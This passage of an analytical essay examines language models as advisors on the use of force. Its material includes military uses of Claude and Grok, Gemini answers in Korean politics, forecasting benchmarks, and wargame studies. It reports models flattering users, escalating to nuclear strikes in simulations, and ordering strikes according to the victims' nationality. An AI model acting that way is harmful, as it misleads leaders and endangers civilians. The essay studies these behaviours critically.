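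Language models have also been used much closer to combat. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and the US military struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours using Maven, a targeting system built by the software company Palantir. *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (The News) cites a *Washington Post* report that Maven contained Anthropic's model Claude. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the military used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. Defense One (2026) describes a smaller role, in which Claude helped the other parts of Maven work together and did not itself recommend targets. The public evidence doesn't show which account is right.

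A senior Pentagon official said the military also used Grok in the strikes, according to Cumhuriyet's *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (2026). The Russian outlet RT, in *Musks Grok AI helped fire 2,000 missiles at Iran*, reports that the statement was a sworn declaration in a lawsuit over the data centres that run Grok. The government was trying to keep those data centres operating, so it had a reason to make Grok sound essential.

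All of this is support for planning and intelligence, not advice on whether to use force, but one can lead quickly to the other. In the spring of 2026, an intelligence report circulated in the US military said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes how the military began planning an operation in response. An analyst had used a chatbot to assess intelligence on the cargo, and the claim was false. US forces were preparing to board the ship, and officials found the error only shortly before the planned operation (Geo News, *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship*, 2026).

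A blogger's retelling of the story, Brittiney V's *“Entirely False” Cargo Identification* (2026), adds that the analyst used AI again to format the conclusion as a standard intelligence report. If so, officers who received it had no obvious reason to trust it less than any other report. KGB headquarters had the same problem when cables from London left out that the source was a newspaper.

The closest thing to a documented case of a leader asking an AI about an attack concerns Venezuela. *Jaw-Dropping Way Trump, 80, Got Talked Into a War Is Leaked* (Tomazin, 2026) summarises a *Time* report that President Trump spent hours questioning Grok during a meeting with Musk in December 2025. According to an unnamed official, he asked how Venezuelans might react if the United States captured their leader, Nicolás Maduro, and Grok answered that many would welcome it. Trump ordered the raid in January,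 and people did celebrate in the streets.

The headline goes well beyond what the story shows. US forces were already attacking Venezuelan boats, and nobody has reported what Trump would have done without Grok. The question about crowds was also easier to answer than what would follow. By October, Venezuelans had still not had a free election.

### One advisor for every question

SPEEDI calculated where radioactive material would go, and NORAD's computers looked for missiles. Because each system did one job, people could, at least in principle, build a record of how well it did that job. A language-model advisor will answer questions about both subjects and about the public mood in Caracas, so no single validation can cover all its uses.

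A high average score can hide a language model's weakness at predicting what foreign leaders will do. Suppose a ministry tests a model on 1,000 questions, of which 950 are routine questions about laws and budgets and 50 are about what foreign leaders will do. If the model gets 96 per cent of the routine questions right but only half of the others, its overall score is about 94 per cent. A minister who knows only that figure will trust the model far too much in a crisis.

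Any record also goes out of date quickly. Imperial College's epidemic code was more than 13 years old in 2020, while AI companies replace their models every few months. A customer may also have to switch models for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Vincent reports that Anthropic wanted its contract to bar the use of its technology for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon demanded unrestricted lawful use. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove its products. A judge ruled in August that this was illegal, but Claude was still missing from GenAI.mil at the end of that month. Officers who had learned where Claude tended to err would have to start again with another model, much as each new district adviser in Vietnam had to start again.

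A language model's assumptions are also harder to find. Researchers could vary CovidSim's 940 inputs and discover that 19 of them caused most of the variation in its results. A language model contains far more numbers, and none of them is labelled as the chance that a Chinese captain will resist boarding. Users can ask the model to list its assumptions, then change one and ask again. This is worth doing, but the list may be incomplete, and it may not describe how the model reached its answer. In *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, Bryson (2026) similarly notes that a chatbot may cite a document that had nothing to do with its answer, so the user has to read the document.

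Written reasons are an improvement on a bare number because a reader can point to specific errors in them. A score of 45 from the VRYAN model would have given a sceptical member of the Politburo almost nothing to argue with. But fluent prose can also make a guess look like an analysis.

### "I asked Gemini"

The best public example of how much the wording of a question matters comes from South Korea. President Lee Jae Myung had the heads of two new agencies, one for prosecutions and one for investigating serious crimes, attend Cabinet meetings. Critics objected that the agencies might have to investigate the government. On 21 October 2026, Lee posted an answer from Gemini under the heading "I asked Gemini". *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (Yi, 2026) reports that the answer supported him on the grounds that the law places both agencies under the president's authority.

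Kim Jae-won, a senior member of the main opposition party, then asked Gemini whether the arrangement could undermine confidence in the investigators' neutrality, and the answer was that it could. The newspaper *Chosun Ilbo* asked Gemini whether the arrangement was right and got the answer that such attendance was uncommon and that the agency heads do not, in principle, attend, according to *事关国政，李在明：我问过AI了* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网.

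Some of these answers are compatible, because Lee asked about legal power and Kim asked about public trust, and a president can have the legal power to do something that damages public trust. One opposition legislator accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question", which may be fair, but the opposition's questions leaned the other way.

*Sycophancy*, a language model's tendency to agree with users or say what they seem to want, may have made the difference larger. Researchers have measured it in experiments, but a few screenshots are not enough to tell how much it mattered here. Older programs could not flatter their users, but the people who supplied the data could, as happened with the body counts.

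Chatbots can give different answers to identical questions, according to two researchers cited in *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (Han, 2026). CovidSim's results also varied randomly, but its users looked at the pattern over many runs. A leader who asks a chatbot once sees a single run, and can ask again if they dislike the answer. A ministry needs months to order five studies and publish the one it likes, while a leader can get five answers from a chatbot in a few minutes.

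Lee's office denied that he was relying on AI to govern. According to 박 (2026), in *靑 “대통령, AI에 국정 기대는 것 아냐”*, its spokesman said that Lee had not discovered the argument through AI and had already made it at a Cabinet meeting on 13 October. On that account, Lee used AI to legitimize an argument he already held.

### No analyst in between

Neil Ferguson's results reached ministers only second-hand, without some of the original conditions and doubts. A leader who asks a chatbot directly can find out what an estimate assumes, or have doubling time explained repeatedly without embarrassment, which would have been useful in March 2020.

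But the people in the middle were also valuable, because a good scientific adviser knows which models have failed before and can tell a prime minister that a question has no reliable answer. When a leader consults a chatbot directly, that judgement falls to the leader, who is probably the busiest person in the government and may know little about the model's record. Putting an analyst between them does not guarantee sound judgement either, because the analyst may trust the chatbot and everyone else may trust the analyst, as the case of the Chinese ship shows.

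### Rivals with the same advisor

American and Soviet warning systems had different sensors and faults, but governments today may consult the same few language models, or models trained on much the same text. The US military used Claude against Iran, and CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* reports that an Iran-linked adversary used Claude to try to target American naval forces.

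Suppose two governments are in a standoff, and each asks an AI whether the other will back down under pressure. If each uses an unrelated model that gets such questions wrong one time in five, both will be wrong together in 4 per cent of crises. If they use the same model and its errors coincide completely, the figure is 20 per cent. A model that overrates the effect of pressure would encourage both sides to stand firm. (A shared advisor might also have a benefit, because each government could get a better idea of what the other was hearing.)

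For hard questions, Bryson usually tries several independent models, preferably from different countries. This should help for the same reason averaging helped with COVID-19 forecasts, but only where the models make different mistakes.

### What an AI advisor can do better

A language model could have read everything that American advisers in Vietnam sent to Saigon and picked out the hamlets where an adviser's comments contradicted the hamlet's grade. Headquarters would have had much less need to strip out local detail.

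An AI advisor can also argue against the view it has just defended. The Korean politicians showed this unintentionally when, between them, they got arguments for both sides from the same product in about two days. An official trying to make a good decision could have asked for both in one session.

Language-model advisors can also be tested more thoroughly. Nobody could have given Wohlstetter's team the same problem a thousand times with the countries renamed or the order of the options reversed. This is easy to do with a language model, and testers can use it to see how far the advice depends on things that shouldn't matter. They can also have the model attach a probability to each answer, then check whether the events it rates at 70 per cent happen about 70 per cent of the time. Testing can't produce data on how nuclear wars start, but a government can use it to learn a lot about an AI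 advisor before relying on it.

### How accurate they are now

Forecasting contests offer validation in the strict sense, because the answers do not yet exist when developers build the models. Metaculus' *FutureEval* runs the major models on most of the open questions on its forecasting site and scores them once the outcomes are known. It also holds tournaments for developers' own forecasting bots, and professional forecasters answer some of the same questions.

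Forecasting bots started well behind professional forecasters. Metaculus headed its results for the first quarter of 2025 "Pro Forecasters Crush Bots". In spring 2026, a bot built on one of Anthropic's Claude models came 33rd out of 1,130 entrants in the Metaculus Cup, another of the site's contests, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. That result somewhat overstates its performance, because many entrants answered only a few questions. The bot also ranked 33rd among the 54 entrants who answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

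A separate contest, ForecastBench, shows the improvement more clearly. Forecasters there receive a *Brier score*, the average over all questions of

(p − o)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50 per cent earns 0.25. In October 2025 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in such contests, scored 0.081 and the best model 0.101, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. That is like missing by 28 percentage points every time instead of 32. By July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* judged that the gap had probably closed.

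These contests use questions with clear answers and deadlines, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. The best bots are also tuned for forecasting, unlike the chatbot a president might use on a phone. Questions about force are usually conditional. If a leader asks what would happen after a strike and then decides against it, nobody finds out whether the answer was right.

A model's reliability also depends on how often it guesses when it lacks the answer. Suppose two models each answer 80 out of 100 questions correctly. On the other 20, the first guesses wrongly 12 times and declines to answer 8 times, so 87 per cent of the answers it gives are right. The second guesses wrongly once and declines 19 times, so 99 per cent of its answers are right. A test that counts only right answers would rank the two equally, even though a staff officer can rely on the second far more safely.

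A system that matches superforecasters in forecasting contests deserves about as much weight as a superforecaster on similar questions. A leader who dismisses its answers to those questions because "it's only a chatbot" is relying on it too little, and most leaders have no superforecasters to ask instead. The contest record is much weaker evidence that the system can predict how an enemy will respond to a threat nobody has made before, so a leader has to judge that kind of answer by the reasons it gives.

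### Does it matter whether the machine can reason?

Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, make a more basic objection, which concerns decisions to go to war rather than targeting once a war has begun. They argue that language models imitate human expression so well that people credit them with deliberation, judgement and understanding, which they lack. The models predict which symbol is likely to come next in a series, so in Erskine and Miller's view they "always make things up" and are sometimes right. Leaders who don't understand this will defer to language models even more than people already defer to computers. They may also hold the machine, rather than themselves, morally responsible for the decision.

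The claim that these systems cannot reason was already hard to defend when Erskine and Miller made it. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The problems were new, and the models had to write full proofs. A system that only produced plausible text could hardly do this, because one plausible but false step can invalidate a proof. The forecasting results are also hard to explain if the models are right only by coincidence.

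Erskine and Miller could reply that real deliberation requires understanding what war means, and that proving a theorem is not evidence of such understanding. They may be right, but a leader mainly needs to know whether the advice is likely to be sound, and a philosophical account of understanding does not help with that. Judgements about war are also harder to check than proofs, which mathematicians can verify line by line, because nobody can test a prediction of how a war will go until the war has started.

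Their worry about deference still applies. A language model's confident, courteous prose will sound equally convincing on questions where the model has a good record and on those where it has none. As models improve, deference to them will be justified more often, and people will find it harder to notice when it isn't.

### Something to blame

On the first day of the Iran war, a strike on a girls' school in the city of Minab killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. O'Connor (2026) writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that media reports have attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so outsiders can't tell how much each factor contributed. Blaming the AI may be accurate, but it would also be convenient for whoever left the old data in place or ignored the warnings. Larry Lewis,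 a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk comes from nobody checking the answer afterwards, not from whether a human or a machine decides.

Leaders have also used human experts' advice to avoid responsibility for their decisions, as some British ministers did in 2020. But Vallance and Whitty could later tell an inquiry what they had advised. A chatbot cannot correct a minister who misquotes it, and once its maker has withdrawn that version, nobody can ask it the same question again. Unless someone saved the exchange, the minister's account may be the only one.

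Lee's critics could test his claim within a day because he had posted Gemini's answer publicly, and they mocked him for it. When reporters on Air Force One asked Trump in September how he uses AI, he replied, "Well, I don't want to tell you that," which left them with nothing to check.

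## Experiments with AI advice in military and diplomatic crises

Experiments let researchers observe how volunteers use AI advice, whereas a president can refuse to tell reporters how he uses AI. Researchers can record a volunteer's answer, show the volunteer some advice, and see whether the answer changes. Other researchers work without human participants and ask language models what a country in a crisis should do.

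### Cadets, civilians and wrong advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether they described the adviser as well tested or still in testing, and whether the recommendation was right.

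People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate depended on how much they knew about AI and how often they had used it. It was about 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this.

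But a readiness to switch is not quite the same as over-reliance. The recommendations were right only about half the time, so in hindsight participants would have done best to ignore them all. They could not know this, and those told that a system had "undergone extensive testing and training" had a decent reason to follow it.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. The main test used only the easier rounds, where anyone could check the advice against the picture. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and civilians about 18 per cent, after adjusting for practice scores and other differences. Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to switch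 when the adviser was described as well tested, but the description made almost no difference to civilians.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI may explain the cadets' better judgement. Their regression gives little support to the role of AI experience, because a person's background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. The two groups also answered at different times, the civilians in 2022 and the cadets three years later.

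The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice equally often, in about 45 per cent of trials. This figure is probably misleading because it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the person. Someone who was right and kept their answer after the AI agreed would then count as averse to algorithms. If each of the 702 civilians had five easy rounds and received AI advice in four-ninths of them, there would be 1,560 easy rounds with AI advice, close to the paper's count of 1,592.

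Results from cadets also may not apply to generals. Kahn and colleagues note that research on how militaries respond to AI advice in practice is limited. They cite surveys by Paul Lushenko in which military respondents trusted AI in theory but held conservative views about its proper use. Officers may act differently in a crisis than their survey answers suggest.

### Forecasting help, persuasion and flattery

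A language model gives advice in conversation, so it can help or mislead in more ways than a label on an aircraft can. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) had 991 people answer forecasting questions with the help of a language model. Their forecasts were 24 to 28 per cent more accurate than those of a control group that used a weaker model. An assistant instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates helped nearly as much as one instructed to forecast well. The study used only six questions, and one of them had an unusually large effect on the results.

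Models can also change people's opinions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and different prompts made them up to 27 per cent more persuasive. The most effective method was to fill the conversation with factual claims, but the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A leader who treats detail as a sign of reliability could therefore be misled.

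For a leader who already has a plan, sycophancy may matter more. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) had more than 3,000 people discuss political topics with chatbots. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. People also considered the sycophantic chatbot unbiased and the challenging one highly biased. If ministers react the same way, they will tend to keep the less helpful advisor. But the participants were ordinary people discussing politics, without intelligence reports or colleagues to contradict them.

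### The first crisis simulations

In the other kind of experiment, the model makes the decision itself. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested several models this way. In each game, copies of one model ran eight invented countries through a 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. Most models escalated, sometimes suddenly and with no clear pattern, and a few games ended in nuclear use. Rivera and colleagues suggested that the models had learned from international relations research, which covers how countries escalate much more than how they stop, but did not test this.

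The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with human national-security experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, whose own study is described next, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are long obsolete. The escalation was also easier to reduce than the headlines suggested. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) added two simple, non-technical interventions to Rivera and colleagues' game, and escalation fell substantially.

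### The King's College nuclear games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, the best-known recent study, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for 21 games in total. State Alpha had more warheads and better technology. State Beta had a far larger army, and its leader was supposed to be unpredictable and fond of risk.

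Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Each action had a score hidden from the models, such as 450 for a single tactical nuclear strike and 1,000 for full strategic war. The side with the higher score gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a big enough lead won the game.

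The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level.

| Model | Nuclear alerts or higher | Tactical use or higher | Strategic threats or higher | Full strategic war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games (20 of 21) and threats of strategic attack in 76 per cent. Many people repeated the first figure, not always accurately. King's College London began its own press release by saying that the models had threatened nuclear strikes in 95 per cent of scenarios, although Payne's figure was for nuclear use.

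Some of the confusion comes from the definition. A game counts if any action scored 450 or more, but two of the options above that threshold, at 850 and 950, are only threats to attack cities, so a game could count without anyone using a weapon. The software also randomly replaced some nuclear-level actions with more extreme ones to imitate accidents, so a model that chose only to move its weapons forward could end up firing one. These accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games.

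Two of the three full nuclear wars happened because the software escalated GPT-5.2's chosen action to an attack on the enemy's cities. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and several tactical strikes in the other. Only Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war, in one game.

Claude's clean record in the last column was partly luck. Suppose an accident has a 10 per cent chance of happening and is equally likely to raise an action by one, two or three steps. A strategic threat is two steps below full nuclear war, so it would have about a 7 per cent chance of becoming one. Claude reached that level in nine of its 14 games. If it made one such threat in each of the nine, its chance of avoiding full nuclear war in all of them was about 54 per cent.

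A share of games also sounds more alarming than a share of decisions. The games averaged about 31 decisions each. If every decision had an independent 9 per cent chance of crossing the nuclear line, the share of games in which at least one did would be

1 − 0.91³¹ ≈ 95 per cent

The real decisions were not independent. At least 268 of the models' roughly 650 decisions were nuclear alerts, threats or strikes, and the opponent backed down after only a quarter of these. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly.

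### What pushed the models upwards

The players had good reasons to escalate in these games. Whoever escalated further usually gained territory, and nothing after the final turn counted, whereas a real leader who won a border dispute with a nuclear strike would have to live with the consequences.

The value assigned to nuclear war can change a player's best move. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0 and full nuclear war is worth −100. A last-minute strike with a 75 per cent chance of winning and a 5 per cent chance of nuclear war is then worth 0.75 − 5 = −4.25, so losing is much better. If nuclear war counts only as another way to lose, the same strike is worth 0.75, and a player who is about to lose should strike.

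GPT-5.2 behaved rather like that player. In games without a deadline, it was restrained and lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, it won six of eight, and its median highest action rose from 175 (moving nuclear weapons forward) to 900 (between a strategic threat and a final warning). Payne suspects that its training to be harmless raised its threshold for escalation without preventing escalation. He sensibly warns testers that a model that looks safe when it has plenty of time may not be safe when it is about to lose.

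Payne acknowledges that he could not fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the scenarios. The scenarios with deadlines had much more frightening briefings. In one, players read that the side that struck first would probably survive and that "success requires decisive nuclear action". Gemini deliberately chose nuclear war on the fourth turn of that scenario. Another briefing said that all options had to be considered when the alternative was national annihilation. No humans played these games, so nobody knows how many would have launched after reading the same instructions.

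Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, praise Payne's design but object to how others interpreted the study. They argue that wargames exist to study human judgement, so a game between language models provides data only about language models. They also explain the escalation much as Rivera does. The classic texts on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. Officials' private doubts seldom reach the training data.

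This is plausible, but it has not been tested further since 2024. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran their own game between AI players with nuclear weapons and a border dispute. They argue that the source of the escalation is still unknown.

Panda and Reddie's main objection is right about using such games to predict what human leaders will do, but it has less force against Payne's own concern. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," he told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), but models already advise human strategists. Data about language models are useful for finding out what such an advisor might recommend. Payne's games are weaker for this purpose because the models were playing roles, and a staff officer who wants advice would not normally ask a model to answer as a risk-taking premier.

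### Asking for a recommendation

The benchmarks from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI more closely resemble requests for advice. The first, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), put 400 scenarios to seven models. Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2 72B recommended escalation significantly more than the others. Models often gave less forceful advice to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. The paper concluded that using off-the-shelf models for such decisions was high risk unless someone corrected these biases.

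*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to nuclear policy. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on how far to escalate a crisis and the rest on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The team put different countries in the same situation and sometimes added sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options in a new random order each time.

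In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or a nuclear strike. The share of answers recommending either nuclear option ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, another Chinese model. Almost all of GLM's nuclear recommendations were threats. Gemini recommended a nuclear strike more often than any other model, in 1.9 per cent of answers, and was also the most likely to recommend no escalation, at 58 per cent.

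These figures are much lower than Payne's, even though both studies tested GPT-5.2. Part of the difference is that a model has many chances to cross the line during a game but only one when it answers a single question. The benchmark's models also were not playing for a score, and no opponent had just attacked them.

The country being advised affected the models' answers more than the added pressure did. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) reports that models chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. The sentences that added pressure changed the rate by at most about 8 percentage points, and for five of the eight models the effect could have been chance. The difference between countries is not necessarily a bias, because a weak state with few conventional options may have more reason to make nuclear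 threats. The benchmark has no correct answers, so it cannot show whether the difference is a bias.

All five answers matched on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. A model that gave its most common answer 85 per cent of the time would produce five identical answers about as often (0.85⁵, or 44 per cent), so the answers were less erratic than the figure suggests. But the inconsistency was concentrated in a third of the prompts, where no answer came up more than three times in five.

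The language and framing of a question can change how a model responds. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the last round of a game in which one side had nuclear weapons and the other could not retaliate. Some recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several refused to answer a direct question about launching, but all nine took part when the same choice was presented as a move in an academic game, so a refusal in one test is weak evidence that a model will show restraint in another.

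### How far the results carry

By November 2026, Anthropic had moved from Claude Sonnet 4, the model in Payne's games, to Sonnet 5.5. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) describes a test in which a strike would save 1,000 of a country's own civilians and kill 1,000 of the enemy's. Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in 27 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were Chinese and in none when they were American. The effect was weaker in Haiku 5.5 and absent in Opus 5.5, two other Claude models of the same generation. This was a blogger's informal experiment with one scenario, but it suggests that even a result for one current model may not apply to closely related ones.

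Comparing models with people would be especially useful, because a recommendation that looks reckless may be what most officials would choose too. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), which ran models through crisis exercises designed to train people, notes that such systematic comparisons are still scarce.

Commentators have drawn opposite conclusions from this evidence. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no wargame with language models should inform policy without a safety case that outsiders can audit, and that for now the games should be used only to stress-test the models. One danger he lists is "decision laundering", which sounds much like legitimation. Another arises when a model both plays a country and referees the game, because it then determines both what the country attempts and what happens as a result.

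Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, cites Payne's 95 per cent figure but still wants commanders to use AI. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026), he proposes keeping launch decisions with people and having a model estimate how an enemy might respond. In his hypothetical example, the model gives a 68 per cent chance that China would answer an attack on a naval base with conventional strikes, and a 10 per cent chance that it would destroy the American base on Guam with a nuclear weapon. He writes that if models can predict such responses better than people, it would be irresponsible not to use them.

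Nobody has shown that AI models can predict an adversary's moves in a crisis. Payne's games offer a little evidence, since the models had to predict each other's moves. Claude's predictions were close to the actual move 66 per cent of the time, GPT-5.2's 59 per cent and Gemini's 51 per cent. The predictions tended to fail when accuracy mattered most. In one game, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns, and Gemini predicted that it would stay with conventional weapons on the next. GPT-5.2 instead ordered tactical nuclear strikes, which the game's accident rule turned into full nuclear war. A commander who trusted a model because of its good record in the quiet part of a crisis could make the same mistake.

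### Would a leader change course?

For an AI advisor to push a country towards war, three things have to happen. A leader has to consult it, it has to recommend something more forceful than the leader had in mind, and the leader has to change the decision as a result. In symbols,

chance of a changed decision = P(asks) × P(more forceful advice | asks) × P(switches | such advice)

The crisis simulations are relevant to the second term. The third, which is the least tested, is a version of the reliance level that Guo and colleagues proposed. Among cadets given wrong advice about aircraft, it was around 8 per cent. No comparable figure exists for heads of government, and the cadets' figure is a poor guide because their situation was so different. Cadets had seconds to decide, worked alone and could check the picture, whereas a prime minister usually has hours and a room full of advisers but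 nothing to check the answer against. The extra time and the advisers should make deference less likely, but being unable to check the answer should make it more likely.

Horowitz and Kahn thought the public was a fair substitute for the junior personnel who identify aircraft, and suggested that future research study elites. Such a study could put former ministers and generals in a crisis exercise where they write down a decision, receive advice from either a language model or a human aide, and then decide again. The exercise would still lack real stakes, but it would measure how often experienced people change a decision about force on a language model's recommendation.

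## Checks on the use of models by leaders

Nobody yet knows how often an AI's recommendation would change a leader's mind about using force, but governments and banks have had checks on older kinds of advice for decades. They introduced most of these checks after failures, and the evidence about those failures is much better than the evidence that the checks work.

### Weighing more than one interpretation

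When the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reviewed the war scare of 1983, it disagreed with many of the American analysts' conclusions but worried more about how they had reached them. In two estimates from 1984, the analysts strongly denied that Soviet leaders saw a genuine danger of war, although they had little intelligence about what those leaders thought. Both estimates included alternative scenarios, but this was not enough, because the analysts explained away the facts that didn't fit the scenario they preferred.

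For questions of grave importance, the Board wanted analysts to state each major interpretation in full and give it two weights, a rough probability, such as "two to one", and the harm to the United States of wrongly rejecting it. The Board suggested three interpretations of the war scare. The numbers below are invented to show how the method works.

| Interpretation | Probability | Harm if wrongly rejected | Probability × harm |
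|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet leaders are spreading propaganda to slow American rearmament | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| They are exaggerating the threat because of a power struggle or economic failure | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 |
| They really fear an American first strike | 0.2 | 50 | 10 |

The least likely interpretation matters most here. It would still matter most at any probability above about 1.5 per cent, provided the other two kept their relative odds. Analysts could therefore agree on which interpretation to worry about most even if their estimates of its probability differed widely.

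The president would only have to look for steps with little downside that would help if the third interpretation were true, such as making a nuclear exercise less provocative, and he could do this without believing the interpretation.

The Board's method leaves out the harm done by acting on an interpretation that is false. If the Soviet campaign was propaganda, cancelling the Pershing II deployment would have given Moscow what it wanted. In the example, suppose acting on the third interpretation would prevent all of the harm if the interpretation is true. There is an 80 per cent chance it is false, so acting makes sense only if the harm done by acting in that case is below 12.5 (because 0.8 × 12.5 = 10). Changing an exercise would easily pass that test, but cancelling the missiles might not.

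The harm column is also easy to abuse. Someone who raises the harm from 50 to 5,000 can keep the third interpretation ranked first even if its probability is only 1 in 5,000. A committee using this method has to debate the harms as carefully as the probabilities.

A 1983 review for the director of the CIA recommended that every estimate list future developments that would change its conclusions, and the Board also endorsed this. Analysts tend to stick with their first judgement after the evidence has changed, and a list written in advance makes this harder.

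This was a proposal based on one episode, and historians still dispute what Soviet leaders believed. The Board expected analysts to adopt the method only if policymakers insisted on it.

An AI advisor could make the method much faster. A leader can ask for the competing interpretations in a minute, then repeat the request to see whether the probabilities stay about the same. The leader should judge the harms, since those judgements are political. The main danger is that the list omits an interpretation, because people who are given a complete-looking list are unlikely to look for another. Staff should therefore write their own list before they see the AI's.

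### A separate checker

In October 2012 the British government cancelled its award of the InterCity West Coast rail franchise. A losing bidder had challenged the award in court, and officials then found mistakes in how they had modelled inflation and passenger numbers. HM Treasury's *Review of quality assurance*, led by the Treasury's top civil servant, Nicholas Macpherson, examined the models that government departments relied on. It led to a handbook for government analysts, whose new edition is the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025).

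The handbook divides the work among four roles. A commissioner asks for the analysis, an analyst does it, an assurer checks it, and an approver confirms that the checking was good enough. One person may take on several roles in quick or simple work, but the analyst and the assurer must always be different people. The amount of checking depends on how likely an error is and how much damage it could do. If there is too little time, the analysts should write down the known limitations.

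The commissioner also has duties, including using the analysis only for its agreed purpose and respecting its limits. American leaders in Vietnam would have breached these duties when they used hamlet scores as proof that the war was going well.

A handbook like this works only if someone is responsible for applying it. The first edition came out in 2015, but Patrick Vallance still showed the public an outdated chart of winter deaths in 2020.

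Nine years after Macpherson's review, auditors found that departments had applied the government's policy on models unevenly. The National Audit Office's *Financial modelling in government* (2022) counted 962 business-critical models on departments' central registers. Only nine of the 17 departments surveyed had published a register, and only four of those registers had been updated since January 2017. The public could find no information about 45 of the 75 models in the auditors' sample. No single body had overall responsibility for the quality of models. The National Audit Office's *Quality assurance of models* (2023) acknowledged progress but repeated that significant weaknesses remained.

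These figures measure paperwork and openness, so they can't show how many errors the checks prevented. Checks do miss some errors, as when the Department for Education's own process failed to catch one in school funding for 2024–25. The department then commissioned and published an independent review.

Departments may also leave a model off the public list for national security reasons, so outsiders may never learn that a model used in war planning exists, let alone who checked it.

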